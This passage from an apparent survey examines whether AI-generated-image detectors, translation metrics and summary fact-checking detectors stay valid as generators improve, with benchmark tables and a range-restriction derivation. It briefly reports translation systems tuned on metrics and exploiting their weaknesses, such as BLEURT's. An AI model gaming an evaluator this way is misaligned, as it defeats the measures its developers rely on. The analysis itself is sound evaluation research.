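These results again show that some generators leave shared traces. Adding Latent Diffusion to the training data greatly improved detection of later systems that are based on it, such as Stable Diffusion. It also improved detection of Midjourney, a commercial generator whose design is secret.

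Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment in *AI-GenBench*. They divided 36 generators, released between 2017 and 2024, into nine periods of four. They trained detectors on each period and all earlier ones, then tested them on the four generators of the next period. The best average AUROC over the eight tests was 0.942, and the best average accuracy was 85.3%. A detector can therefore identify images from future generators much of the time, if someone keeps retraining it.

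Performance dropped twice, which the average does not show. It dropped slightly when the next period contained Latent Diffusion and three other generators from late 2021, and more when the next period contained three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. Good results on the preceding generators would have done little to predict either drop. The simulation may also slightly overstate performance, because the best detector started from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. DINOv2 is newer than most of the 36 generators and may have been trained on some of their images.

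Some recent detectors have held up better. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, built a detector called FOX on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with only brief further training. Its AUROC averaged 0.974 over 14 generators absent from its training data and was still 0.907 on GPT-Image 2, one of the newest. B-Free and DINO-MAC, another detector based on DINOv3, averaged 0.933 and 0.937 but fell to 0.731 and 0.811 on GPT-Image 2.

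RINE did far worse in the same study. Its AUROC was 0.93 on GigaGAN, an older generator, but 0.29 on GPT-Image 2. A value below 0.5 means it usually gave real photographs higher "fake" scores than generated images. *DailyBench* (2026) reports a similar gap. Several detectors averaged more than 90% on GenImage, a widely used collection of images from older generators, but most caught fewer than half of the images from many recent generators.

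### Would a wider training pool solve the problem?

Many of the failed detectors had learned from only one generator, and there is good evidence that training on more generators helps. Epstein and colleagues found that detectors trained on more past generators performed better on ones that had not yet been released. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports that a detector called SAFE scored above 95% on three benchmarks but about 50% on three others, and attributes the difference to SAFE's single training source. The paper's own method, trained on a larger pool of generators, averaged 90.4% over the 55 test sets in those six benchmarks.

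The best training method also seems to change when the training pool is wider. Retraining all of CLIP on ProGAN images alone ruined its ability to detect diffusion images. In *AI-GenBench*, where the pool kept growing, retraining all of DINOv2 gave an average AUROC of 0.942 on the next period, compared with 0.885 for a frozen DINOv2. A plausible reason is that a varied pool has no single trace that a detector can memorize.

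But the number of generators is a poor measure of how useful a pool is. *SSAFE* (2026) compared four training sets, using a test collection of recent photographs and images from 28 recent generators. The results for real photographs and one of those generators, GPT-Image-1, show the difference:

| Training images | Generation methods in training | GPT-Image-1 images caught | Real photographs recognized |
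|---|---|---|---|
| 288,000 | 2 | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| 50,000 | 35 | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| 50,000 | 28 | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 94.2% | 98.3% |

The detector trained on the widest pool caught every GPT-Image-1 image, but it also labeled 70% of real photographs as fake. A detector trained on a carefully chosen set, with eight generation methods and a fifth as many images, did far better overall. Training on recent images does not ensure high accuracy either. *AIGI-26* (2026) trained six detectors on a varied collection of images from modern generators, then tested them on a second collection. Accuracy on the second collection's images from seven generators, including FLUX.2 and GPT-Image 2, ranged from 45% to 82%.

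The most striking success came from a detector whose fake training images were all from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) built this detector by training a linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 features. It averaged 96.4% on the eight generators in GenImage and 94.0% on four collections of images from social media and internet forums. The same method with the older DINOv2 averaged 85.2% and 63.6%.

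Zhou, He and colleagues think DINOv3 does better because it learned from more recent web data, which contains many AI-generated images. They found that web addresses from two large AI-image sites became much more common in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from 2023 onward. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that captions may also help models that learn from both images and text, since a caption can identify an image as AI-generated. Zhou, He and colleagues did not train versions of a model with and without such images, so their explanation remains unproven. If it is right, the vision model had already learned from a wide range of AI-generated images, possibly including some from the generators in the test, so the classifier was not generalizing from a 2022 generator to later ones.

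### Do held-out scores predict later scores?

In the same study, detectors that did better on held-out generators also tended to do better on images in circulation. Zhou, He and colleagues tested 18 detectors, all but one trained on the same Stable Diffusion images, on both GenImage and the four collections from the internet. They do not report a correlation, but their figures give one of about 0.75 between the detectors' averages on GenImage and their averages on the internet collections.

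That relation is fairly strong but uneven. The twelve detectors that scored below 86% on GenImage scored between 52% and 65% on the internet images. Of the six that scored 89% or more, five scored between 82% and 94%. The sixth, OMAT, fell from 94.6% to 63.6%. A linear classifier on another vision model, SigLIP2, had almost the same GenImage score but fell only to 82.2%. In this group, a poor held-out score reliably predicted a poor result on the internet images, but a good score did not guarantee a good result.

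The correlation may also overstate how much the held-out test can predict. Four of the five detectors that did well on both used recent vision models. If those models had already been trained on AI-generated images from the web, this could have raised both scores. The fifth, DDA, was trained on real images that had been passed through a latent diffusion model's decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into a picture. Many diffusion models use this kind of decoder, so DDA's success may last only as long as new generators keep using it.

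## Machine translation metrics over two decades of better systems

Translation metrics grade quality, so they resemble reward models and AI judges more closely than image detectors do. They also have the longest record. Researchers have compared metrics with human ratings of new translation systems every year since 2007. In that time, the field moved from hand-written rules to statistical models, then to neural networks and general-purpose language models.

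### How the metrics work and how WMT tests them

BLEU counts the words that a translation shares with its reference. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) instead passes the reference and the translation together through BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), and computes a score from one of those vectors. Training adjusts the whole model to minimize the squared difference between that score and a human rating. COMET uses the source sentence as well as the reference, which gives it some protection against a poor reference.

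WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs two linked competitions. In one, teams submit translation systems, and people rate the output. In the other, developers of metrics score the same translations without seeing the ratings, and the organizers measure how well the scores agree with the ratings. A learned metric can train only on ratings from earlier years, which makes the metrics competition hard to game and close to a release-date split repeated every year.

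But much else changes between years. For its 2026 metrics competition, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, and adopted a new method of human rating. A drop in a metric's correlation from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that the metric has become less valid. It helps to check whether the correlation of an unchanged metric also dropped.

BLEU has barely changed since 2002, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that its correlation with human ratings of translations between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because the systems compared then included strong rule-based ones, which tend to get low BLEU scores even when people like their translations. By 2019 most of the systems were neural, and most metrics correlated well with human ratings. So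 BLEU became more valid while translation improved a great deal, apparently because the kind of system changed.

### The best four systems of 2019

In 2019 the organizers of the metrics competition found that, across all the systems for a language pair, the leading metrics had correlations with human ratings of around 0.9. They then ranked the systems by human rating and recalculated the correlations for smaller and smaller groups at the top, down to the best four. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlations shrank as the weaker systems dropped out, and they approached zero or turned negative for the last four. Metrics appeared to be able to separate good systems from bad ones but not to rank the best, which is what developers most often need them to do.

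Mathur and colleagues doubted this explanation. If stronger systems were the cause, the decline should have been sharpest in the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human translators. The correlations fell for German–English and English–German, but stayed the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

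The organizers' method also changed the number of systems at every step. Mathur and colleagues kept it constant by sliding a window of four or eight systems along the ranking, from worst to best. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of about 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth, but about −1 on those ranked first to fourth. The two windows share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the result. The learned metric ESIM showed the opposite pattern. Larger windows gave steadier correlations, but the correlations showed no consistent trend with system quality at either window size. Most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems, which the researchers concluded was too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

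They were just as critical of the high correlations over all systems. A metric that only separates one terrible system from the others can correlate highly with human ratings, because that system lies so far from the rest. To find such outliers, they divided each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed any system with a result above 2.5.

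| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the source, gave the worst English–German system a suitably low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to human ratings. Removing outliers can also hide a metric's real mistakes. BLEU's correlation with human ratings for Gujarati–English rose when the outlier was removed, because BLEU had overrated that system.

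Testing an evaluator on held-out generators has the same problem. If the pool contains one or two very weak models, almost any evaluator will have a high system-level correlation, but that correlation is weak evidence of how well the evaluator will compare two good models.

Mathur and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems. Translation papers commonly reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but such gains matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when two systems were three to five points apart, their human ratings did not differ significantly in about a quarter of cases. Using more metrics was a weak safeguard, because over half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics.

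Five years later, Lavie and colleagues estimated that a three-point BLEU lead gave 80% confidence that human ratings would also show a significant difference. The two analyses used different methods and languages, so they are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that a BLEU point had become less informative.

### Range restriction

Mathur and colleagues suggested that correlations are low in some groups of systems because those systems are so close in quality. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and a short derivation shows how large it can be.

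Suppose a metric gives a system of quality Q the score

M = a + bQ + e,

where e is an error unrelated to Q. Let s be the standard deviation of quality among the systems and d the standard deviation of the error. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + d²).

Choose the units of M so that its variance is 1 for the original systems. Quality then contributes r² of that variance and error contributes 1 − r². Now take a new group of systems whose spread in quality is only u times as large. The contribution of quality shrinks to r²u², while the contribution of error stays at 1 − r², so the new correlation is

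r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this is 0.27 / √0.2629, or about 0.53. The metric's error has not changed at all.

The measured correlation can be negative in a small sample, even though range restriction cannot make the true correlation negative. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution and the true correlation is 0.53, a sample of four systems gives a negative correlation about one time in six, which would be about three of 18 language pairs.

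Range restriction still makes the metric less useful for choosing between systems, even though its scores are as accurate as before. Under the same assumption, the metric orders a random pair of the original systems correctly 86% of the time, but a random pair from the narrower group only 68% of the time. The cause matters for predicting future validity, because a metric affected only by range restriction will do well again when someone compares systems that are further apart, whereas a metric that has decayed will do worse than it used to on those systems too.

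The way to tell them apart is to look at the error instead of the correlation. In this invented example, b is 1 and quality is on a 100-point scale:

| Systems | Spread of quality (s) | Metric's error (d) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 4.8 | 0.90 |
| New, closer together | 3 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
| New, real decay | 10 | 9.7 | 0.72 |
| New, closer together and real decay | 3 | 9.7 | 0.30 |

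The metric in the second row has half the error of the one in the third, but it looks worse if judged by correlation alone. A developer can fit a line to the metric scores and human ratings of old systems, then check where new systems fall around it. The metric has decayed for the new systems if they are scattered more widely, follow a flatter slope, or sit mostly on one side of the line. The rule-based systems that BLEU underrated would have been on one side.

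If there are too few systems to fit a line, the developer can compare groups of systems with the same spread, or pairs that are equally far apart in human ratings. Errors in the human ratings complicate all of this. As real differences between systems shrink, those errors make up more of the rated differences, so the correlation falls further than the formula predicts.

### Training on poor translations and testing on good ones

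The developers of BLEURT worried that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019. To simulate such a shift, Sellam and colleagues sorted translations from the 2017 competition into ten equal bins by human rating, from B = 1 for the worst to B = 10 for the best. They kept each translation for training with probability 1/B^α and for testing with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. The larger the skew factor α, the more the training data consists of bad translations and the test data of good ones. The last column below follows from the sampling formula:

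| Skew factor α | Training records kept | Share of those from the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 84% |

The researchers skewed the training and test data separately to distinguish the effects of each. As the test data moved toward good translations, every metric agreed less with human ratings, including BLEU and BERTScore, which compares words by their BERT vectors. Neither of these two learns from human ratings, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain their decline. Sellam and colleagues mention the common explanation that translations with similar ratings are harder to rank, which is another case of range restriction.

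Skewing the training data hurt only the learned metric, and the damage depended on how the researchers had trained it. A version of BLEURT fine-tuned directly from BERT on human ratings fell below BERTScore at α = 1.0 and below BLEU from α = 1.5 onward. The full version fell below these simpler metrics only at α = 3.0.

The full version of BLEURT had an extra stage of pre-training before it was trained on human ratings. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by replacing words with BERT's predictions, translating passages into another language and back, or deleting words. BLEURT learned to predict several automatic measures of how each copy differed from the original, such as its BERTScore and whether one text implied or contradicted the other. Because these differences were of many kinds, large and small, good translations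 were less likely to fall outside the range of its training data.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a model of the future. The training set shrinks as the skew grows, to about 640 records at α = 3.0, so a lack of data may explain part of the collapse. The good translations also came from the same 2017 systems as the bad ones, so the test raises translation quality without introducing new kinds of system.

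BLEURT's results on later competitions don't have these weaknesses. Sellam and colleagues trained it on earlier years' ratings and measured its agreement with people by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation (multiplied by 100 here). BLEURT scored 35.6 on the 2018 systems and 33.8 on the 2019 systems, compared with 32.9 and 32.0 for the best version of BERTScore. The extra pre-training added only 1.1 points in 2018 and 0.6 in 2019. Larger sets of human ratings probably reduced the need for it, but the small gain also suggests that real drift over a year or two was much milder than the simulated drift.

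### When language models became the translators

General-purpose language models then entered the competition as translators. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the report by Freitag and colleagues on the 2024 metrics competition, broadly answered no, because fine-tuned neural metrics still performed well on the language models' translations.

The 2025 results were less kind to learned metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 translation systems on deliberately difficult texts, partly to avoid the saturation that easy tests produce. Lavie and colleagues used these translations to compare metrics at the level of systems and of segments. They also repeated the system-level comparison without the translation systems that might have been tuned to raise their metric scores:

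| Evaluator | All systems | Without metric-tuned systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model with the reference | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1, similarity of word vectors | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
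| COMETKiwi-22, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 at the system level. A control program that saw only the source text, and so could not tell one translation from another, scored 0.509.

In 2025, COMET-22, which had learned mostly from ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, ranked systems less accurately than BLEU. This was mainly because some systems had used similar metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations, rather than because COMET-22 was out of date. Without those systems, the two metrics were equally accurate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favor systems that choose their output this way. In the extreme case, a translation system learns to exploit the weaknesses of a metric such as BLEURT. Metric-tuned systems do not explain the poor results of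 COMETKiwi-22, which was among the best reference-free metrics of 2022 but was barely better than guessing three years later, with or without those systems.

At the segment level, simple comparisons with the reference beat both the learned metrics and the prompted language models, unlike in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues mention the longer, harder texts and the wider range of languages as possible reasons. Simple metrics also did well at the system level, and the choice of accuracy measure doesn't explain this, because switching to ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the ranking.

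*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reproduces official results for eight language pairs. At the segment level, Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted without a reference, scored 0.736, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. But the organizers had changed the segment measure. The 2025 measure counted correctly ordered pairs of translations, while the new one correlates differences in scores with differences in human ratings, so the reversal from 2025 may be partly due to the new measure.

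Both years used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. In 2026, Gemini scored 0.924, chrF 0.890 and COMET-22 0.862. The score for chrF rose by 0.10 in a year, although the metric itself had not changed. The gap between COMET-22 and chrF narrowed from 0.080 to 0.028. COMET-22, which was trained on translations from 2017–2019, therefore still ranked systems far better than chance and shows no steady decline relative to chrF, a fixed standard.

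There was one clear failure on new behavior. In 2025 some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for instance writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if a human rater gave it less than 10 points out of 100. They measured how well each evaluator found these with the F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophes caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

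| Target language | Second human rater | GPT-4.1 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 42% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 79% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 30% |

The automatic figures overstate how well the evaluators would do in practice, because the researchers used the human labels to choose the best threshold for each one. Range restriction cannot explain these misses, since the difference in quality is very large. The errors were obvious but of a new kind, and the organizers attribute them to language models that do not always follow instructions.

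### Limits of human ratings

All these figures take human ratings as the standard, and the choice of raters can change the result. In 2021 Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors of leading systems from the 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' earlier ranking and showed a clearer preference for human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so testing a metric only against the crowd's ratings would have penalized it for correct judgments.

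Trained raters also disagree with one another. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which ten annotators with a background in English rated 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to make a standard. When the researchers compared pairs of translations of the same text, annotators agreed with the standard about which was better only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. Tencent's AI judge agreed with the standard on 59.9% of the pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved.

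Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues likewise report in *CompactQE* that small open language models correlated with human ratings at the system level more strongly than human annotators agreed with each other. Lavie and colleagues found something similar for identifying catastrophic translations into Icelandic, where GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 54% and the second human rater had 46%. When an evaluator agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, a single set of ratings cannot show whether a disagreement is the evaluator's mistake or the rater's.

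The human ratings used to judge metrics can also change. The 2026 competition asked metrics to identify translations with no errors, as judged by the new method of human rating. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, pointed out that a threshold tuned on the 2025 ratings might be wrong for the new ones, so they looked for a prompt and a model whose results changed little over a range of thresholds, instead of the combination with the highest peak score on old data.

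Raters sometimes rank machine translation systems above the human reference. In the 2025 competition, they put the reference alone in first place for five language pairs, but between ninth and eleventh of 19 for English–Russian, eleventh and thirteenth of 19 for English–Chinese, and ninth and twelfth of 21 for Czech–German. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference cannot reward a translation for improving on it, and may count the improvement as an error.

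Lavie and colleagues compared system-level results between these two groups of language pairs. Where the reference was poor, BLEU scored 0.151 lower, chrF 0.152 lower and YiSi-1 0.163 lower. COMET-22, which also uses the source, scored 0.043 lower, and GPT-4.1, which uses no reference, scored 0.030 lower. If the cause were that the systems were closer together in quality, GPT-4.1's score should have fallen sharply too. Most of the drop therefore looks like a real loss of validity, although the languages in the two groups may differ in other ways. Metrics that rely on a reference become less valid once systems translate better than the people who wrote it.

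For 2026, WMT replaced references written from scratch with machine translations that people corrected, or with references that were synthetically generated and selected. The new references may be better, but they could also favor systems whose style resembles that of the machine translations used to make them.

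## Detectors of factual errors in summaries, sorted by the age of the summarizer

A factual-consistency metric, or detector, estimates whether a source text supports everything in its summary. The best-known benchmark for these detectors groups summaries by the age of the system that wrote them, so it shows how well detectors work on summaries from newer systems.

A summary can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary that calls water odorless when the source passage states that water has a smell.

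### How the detectors work

Suppose an article reports that a company hired 200 people, but the summary puts the number at 300. An entailment-based detector such as SummaC uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It compares the summary's sentences with the article's and returns a low score because no sentence in the article implies the figure of 300. A question-answering detector such as QAFactEval generates questions like "How many people did the company hire?", answers them from both texts and compares the answers. A prompted detector is an AI judge that receives both texts and gives a verdict or a score.

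### Three eras of summarizer

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built the AggreFact benchmark from nine datasets of news summaries that people had labeled for consistency. The articles come from two collections, CNN/DM (CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum. CNN/DM summaries mostly stay close to the original wording, while XSum summaries are single sentences that rephrase much more.

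The researchers sorted the summarizers into three eras. The oldest mostly predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformer systems such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newest contains fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5. This table gives the balanced accuracy of four of the nine detectors, where guessing scores 50%:

| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
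|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, question answering | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv, entailment | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QAFactEval, question answering | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

On CNN/DM, all nine detectors did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest. The five trained detectors lost 10 points on average, and the four that prompt ChatGPT lost 16. There was no such decline on XSum, where the eight detectors with results for every era averaged 58% on the oldest summaries and 60% on the newest, so they were poor throughout.

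Earlier benchmarks had pooled all the summaries, which hid the decline. Of the 3,100 CNN/DM test summaries in AggreFact, 2,166 come from the oldest systems. QAFactEval leads QuestEval by 15 points on the oldest summaries but trails it by 2 on the newest. Weighting each era by its size gives QAFactEval 75.6% and QuestEval 64.8%, an apparent advance of 11 points. Tang and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent progress in detection had been on summaries from outdated systems.

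### Thresholds and wrong labels

Accuracy on CNN/DM fell even though Tang and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each era within each dataset, so an outdated threshold does not explain the decline. The scores of faithful and unfaithful summaries must have overlapped more, and recalibration alone cannot fix that.

The size of the fall is less certain because it depends on how the threshold is chosen. When the researchers used a single threshold for the newest summaries instead of one per dataset, QAFactEval scored 67.8% on CNN/DM, give or take 4 points. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports 54.3% for the same detector on the newest summaries, with the threshold fixed at the midpoint of the scoring range. Choosing the threshold on suitable data can therefore raise the score by up to 13 points, but 67.8% is still 12 points below the 80.3% on the oldest summaries.

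There are also few errors to test detectors on. According to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), 89.8% of the 558 newest CNN/DM test summaries are faithful. That leaves about 57 unfaithful summaries, so each additional one a detector misses lowers its balanced accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

Many of those few labeled errors may not be errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, using language models to find suspicious labels and then examining 344 of them by hand. They found that 6.7% of the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. The newest CNN/DM summaries were the worst affected. Annotators had labeled 47 of those in the sample as unsupported, but only 21 unsupported summaries remained after the corrections.

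Wrong labels can produce a decline without any change in the detector. Suppose annotators catch 90% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones. The last column gives the score of a detector that never makes a mistake:

| Truly unfaithful | Share of "unfaithful" labels that are wrong | Balanced accuracy of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% |

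Balanced accuracy depends on how common factual errors are only if some of the labels are wrong. As summarizers improve, a larger share of the labeled errors are not real errors. This could explain part of the fall on CNN/DM, and it would also fit the lack of a fall on XSum, where the summaries contain more errors. Tang and colleagues did not estimate how accurate the labels were in each era, so we can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

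### How the errors changed

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to newer systems making subtler mistakes than the oldest ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. But the mix of error types they counted changed little. Errors that add something new, rather than misrepresent something in the article, made up about half of the errors on CNN/DM, with a slight decrease over time, and a steady 70% on XSum.

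These categories may be too coarse to show the change. They are also unreliable, since two of the datasets cover the same XSum summaries but have very different mixes of error types. If errors did become harder to detect, they did so mostly within each category, so a developer tracking only the mix, as in the earlier invented example, would not have predicted the fall.

A finer classification of errors shows a large change with the arrival of language models. For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) hired two linguists to mark unsupported passages in summaries that GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B wrote of conversations. One of the researchers then sorted the errors by type and compared them with errors that earlier annotators had marked in BART's summaries.

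About 38% of the language models' errors were "circumstantial inferences", which are plausible but not established by the conversation, compared with 1% of BART's. For example, in one conversation Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up over half of BART's errors and 17% of the language models'. Among errors about who or what a passage refers to, 95% of BART's misread a pronoun or noun, while 58% of the language models' attributed a statement or action to the wrong person.

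The 1% figure could be too low, because the earlier annotators may have let plausible inferences pass. But detection also became harder. ChatGPT with a simple yes-or-no prompt had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on the older models' summaries and 60.3% on the language models' summaries. The question-answering and entailment detectors were near or below chance on both, so their accuracy could not fall much.

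Ferracane and colleagues then had ChatGPT search for each type of error with a separate prompt and check what it found. When the prompts included a few worked examples, this method raised accuracy on the language models' summaries from 61.6% to 70.3%, and on the older summaries from 72.1% to 75.6%. Describing the new kind of error recovered much of the accuracy lost on the language models' summaries, but people first had to read those summaries and identify that kind of error.

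Older detectors may have done well by relying on surface cues. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from superficial features such as word overlap. They tested six detectors on summaries where this classifier was right and on those where it was confidently wrong. All six did worse on the second group, and the performance of the older ones, including one version of SummaC, dropped sharply.

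### Did stronger detectors close the gap?

The first candidates were new methods tested on AggreFact itself. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that splits a summary into short facts, scores how strongly the article entails each one, and keeps the lowest score. It scored 76.0% on the oldest CNN/DM summaries and 73.2% on the newest, while AlignScore, a detector from 2023, fell from 80.2% to 53.4%. Yang and colleagues compared design choices using results on the newest summaries, so FIZZ's score there is probably somewhat inflated.

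FacTool, a prompted detector, apparently improved with newer summarizers, with its score rising from 60.8% to 72.7%. But with a single threshold, it scored only 49.3% on the newest summaries, while FIZZ stayed at 72.6%. The rise is therefore weak evidence that FacTool suits newer summaries.

*MiniCheck* introduced a detector of the same name and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark drawn mostly from the output of recent language models. To create training data for the detector, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two sentences, then wrote versions without one of the two, so the claim was no longer fully supported. The detector's largest version, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% on the benchmark, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 66.5% for QAFactEval.

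The clearest comparison across generations comes from Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They ran the same detectors on AggreFact's newest era and on RAGTruth, whose summaries come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also used FaithBench, with summaries by ten language models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are balanced accuracies for verdicts on whole summaries:

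| Detector | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

On RAGTruth, whose summarizers date from 2023, HHEM and AlignScore fell almost to chance, while the three stronger detectors did as well or nearly as well as they had on summarizers from about 2020. AlignScore failed partly because it judged each summary as a whole, since it reached 67.9% on RAGTruth when a language model first split the summaries into claims. Training on the newer summarizers' output was not enough by itself, as HHEM-2.1-Open, a small successor to HHEM-1.0, scored 64.4% on RAGTruth even though its training data included RAGTruth examples.

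Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries for FaithBench on which popular detectors disagreed, so the low scores on it are not clear evidence of a new gap. If two detectors give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on every summary, exactly one is right each time, and their average accuracy is 50% however good they are on ordinary summaries. Selection may not fully explain the low scores, because MiniCheck and o3-mini were not used to choose the summaries and still did much worse on them than on RAGTruth. However, these two may find the same cases hard as the detectors that were used. A random sample of summaries by the same ten models would show how much selection lowered the scores, but FaithBench does not contain one.

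Tamber and colleagues improved detection on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge human labels. The judge, a language model, sees the other nine summarizers' summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. The test holds out one summarizer at a time, but without regard to release order. Every new article would also need fresh labels. The labels could help with a later summarizer if it makes mistakes about the same passages as earlier ones.

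Using a stronger detector also does not settle what should count as an error. FaithBench separately labels "benign" additions, which are true or reasonable but not supported by the article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted errors counted, and seventh when benign and doubtful ones counted too. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries and rejected the other 34.

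Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found a related problem when AI judges graded 900 answers to factual questions. The judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, often marked true details missing from a short reference answer as errors when asked whether the reference supported everything. Asking about factual correctness instead brought the verdicts closer to human labels for most combinations of judge and generator. A judge's general capability did not by itself determine the size of this bias.

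Wrong labels can also hide progress in detection. Before Seo and colleagues cleaned their data, MiniCheck ranked second of nine detectors, just ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Afterward it ranked fifth, 4 points behind o1. The cleaning may have favored language models somewhat, because the researchers rechecked only labels that at least one such model disputed. However, they left the four models used for this out of the ranking.

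All the summarizers in these human-labeled comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how well current detectors work on summaries from current systems. Older tests also remain in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, measures detection of factual errors on CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, datasets from 2019 and 2020. A high score on them mainly shows that a model can find errors made by summarizers that few people still use.

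## GenEval and the image models that outgrew it

Developers of image generators also kept using an old test, GenEval, released in 2023. It checks whether an image contains what its prompt asked for, such as two backpacks or a dog to the right of a teddy bear. The teams behind Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other generators reported GenEval scores as a main result. An audit in December 2025 compared GenEval scores with human judgments for older and newer generators.

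### How GenEval grades an image

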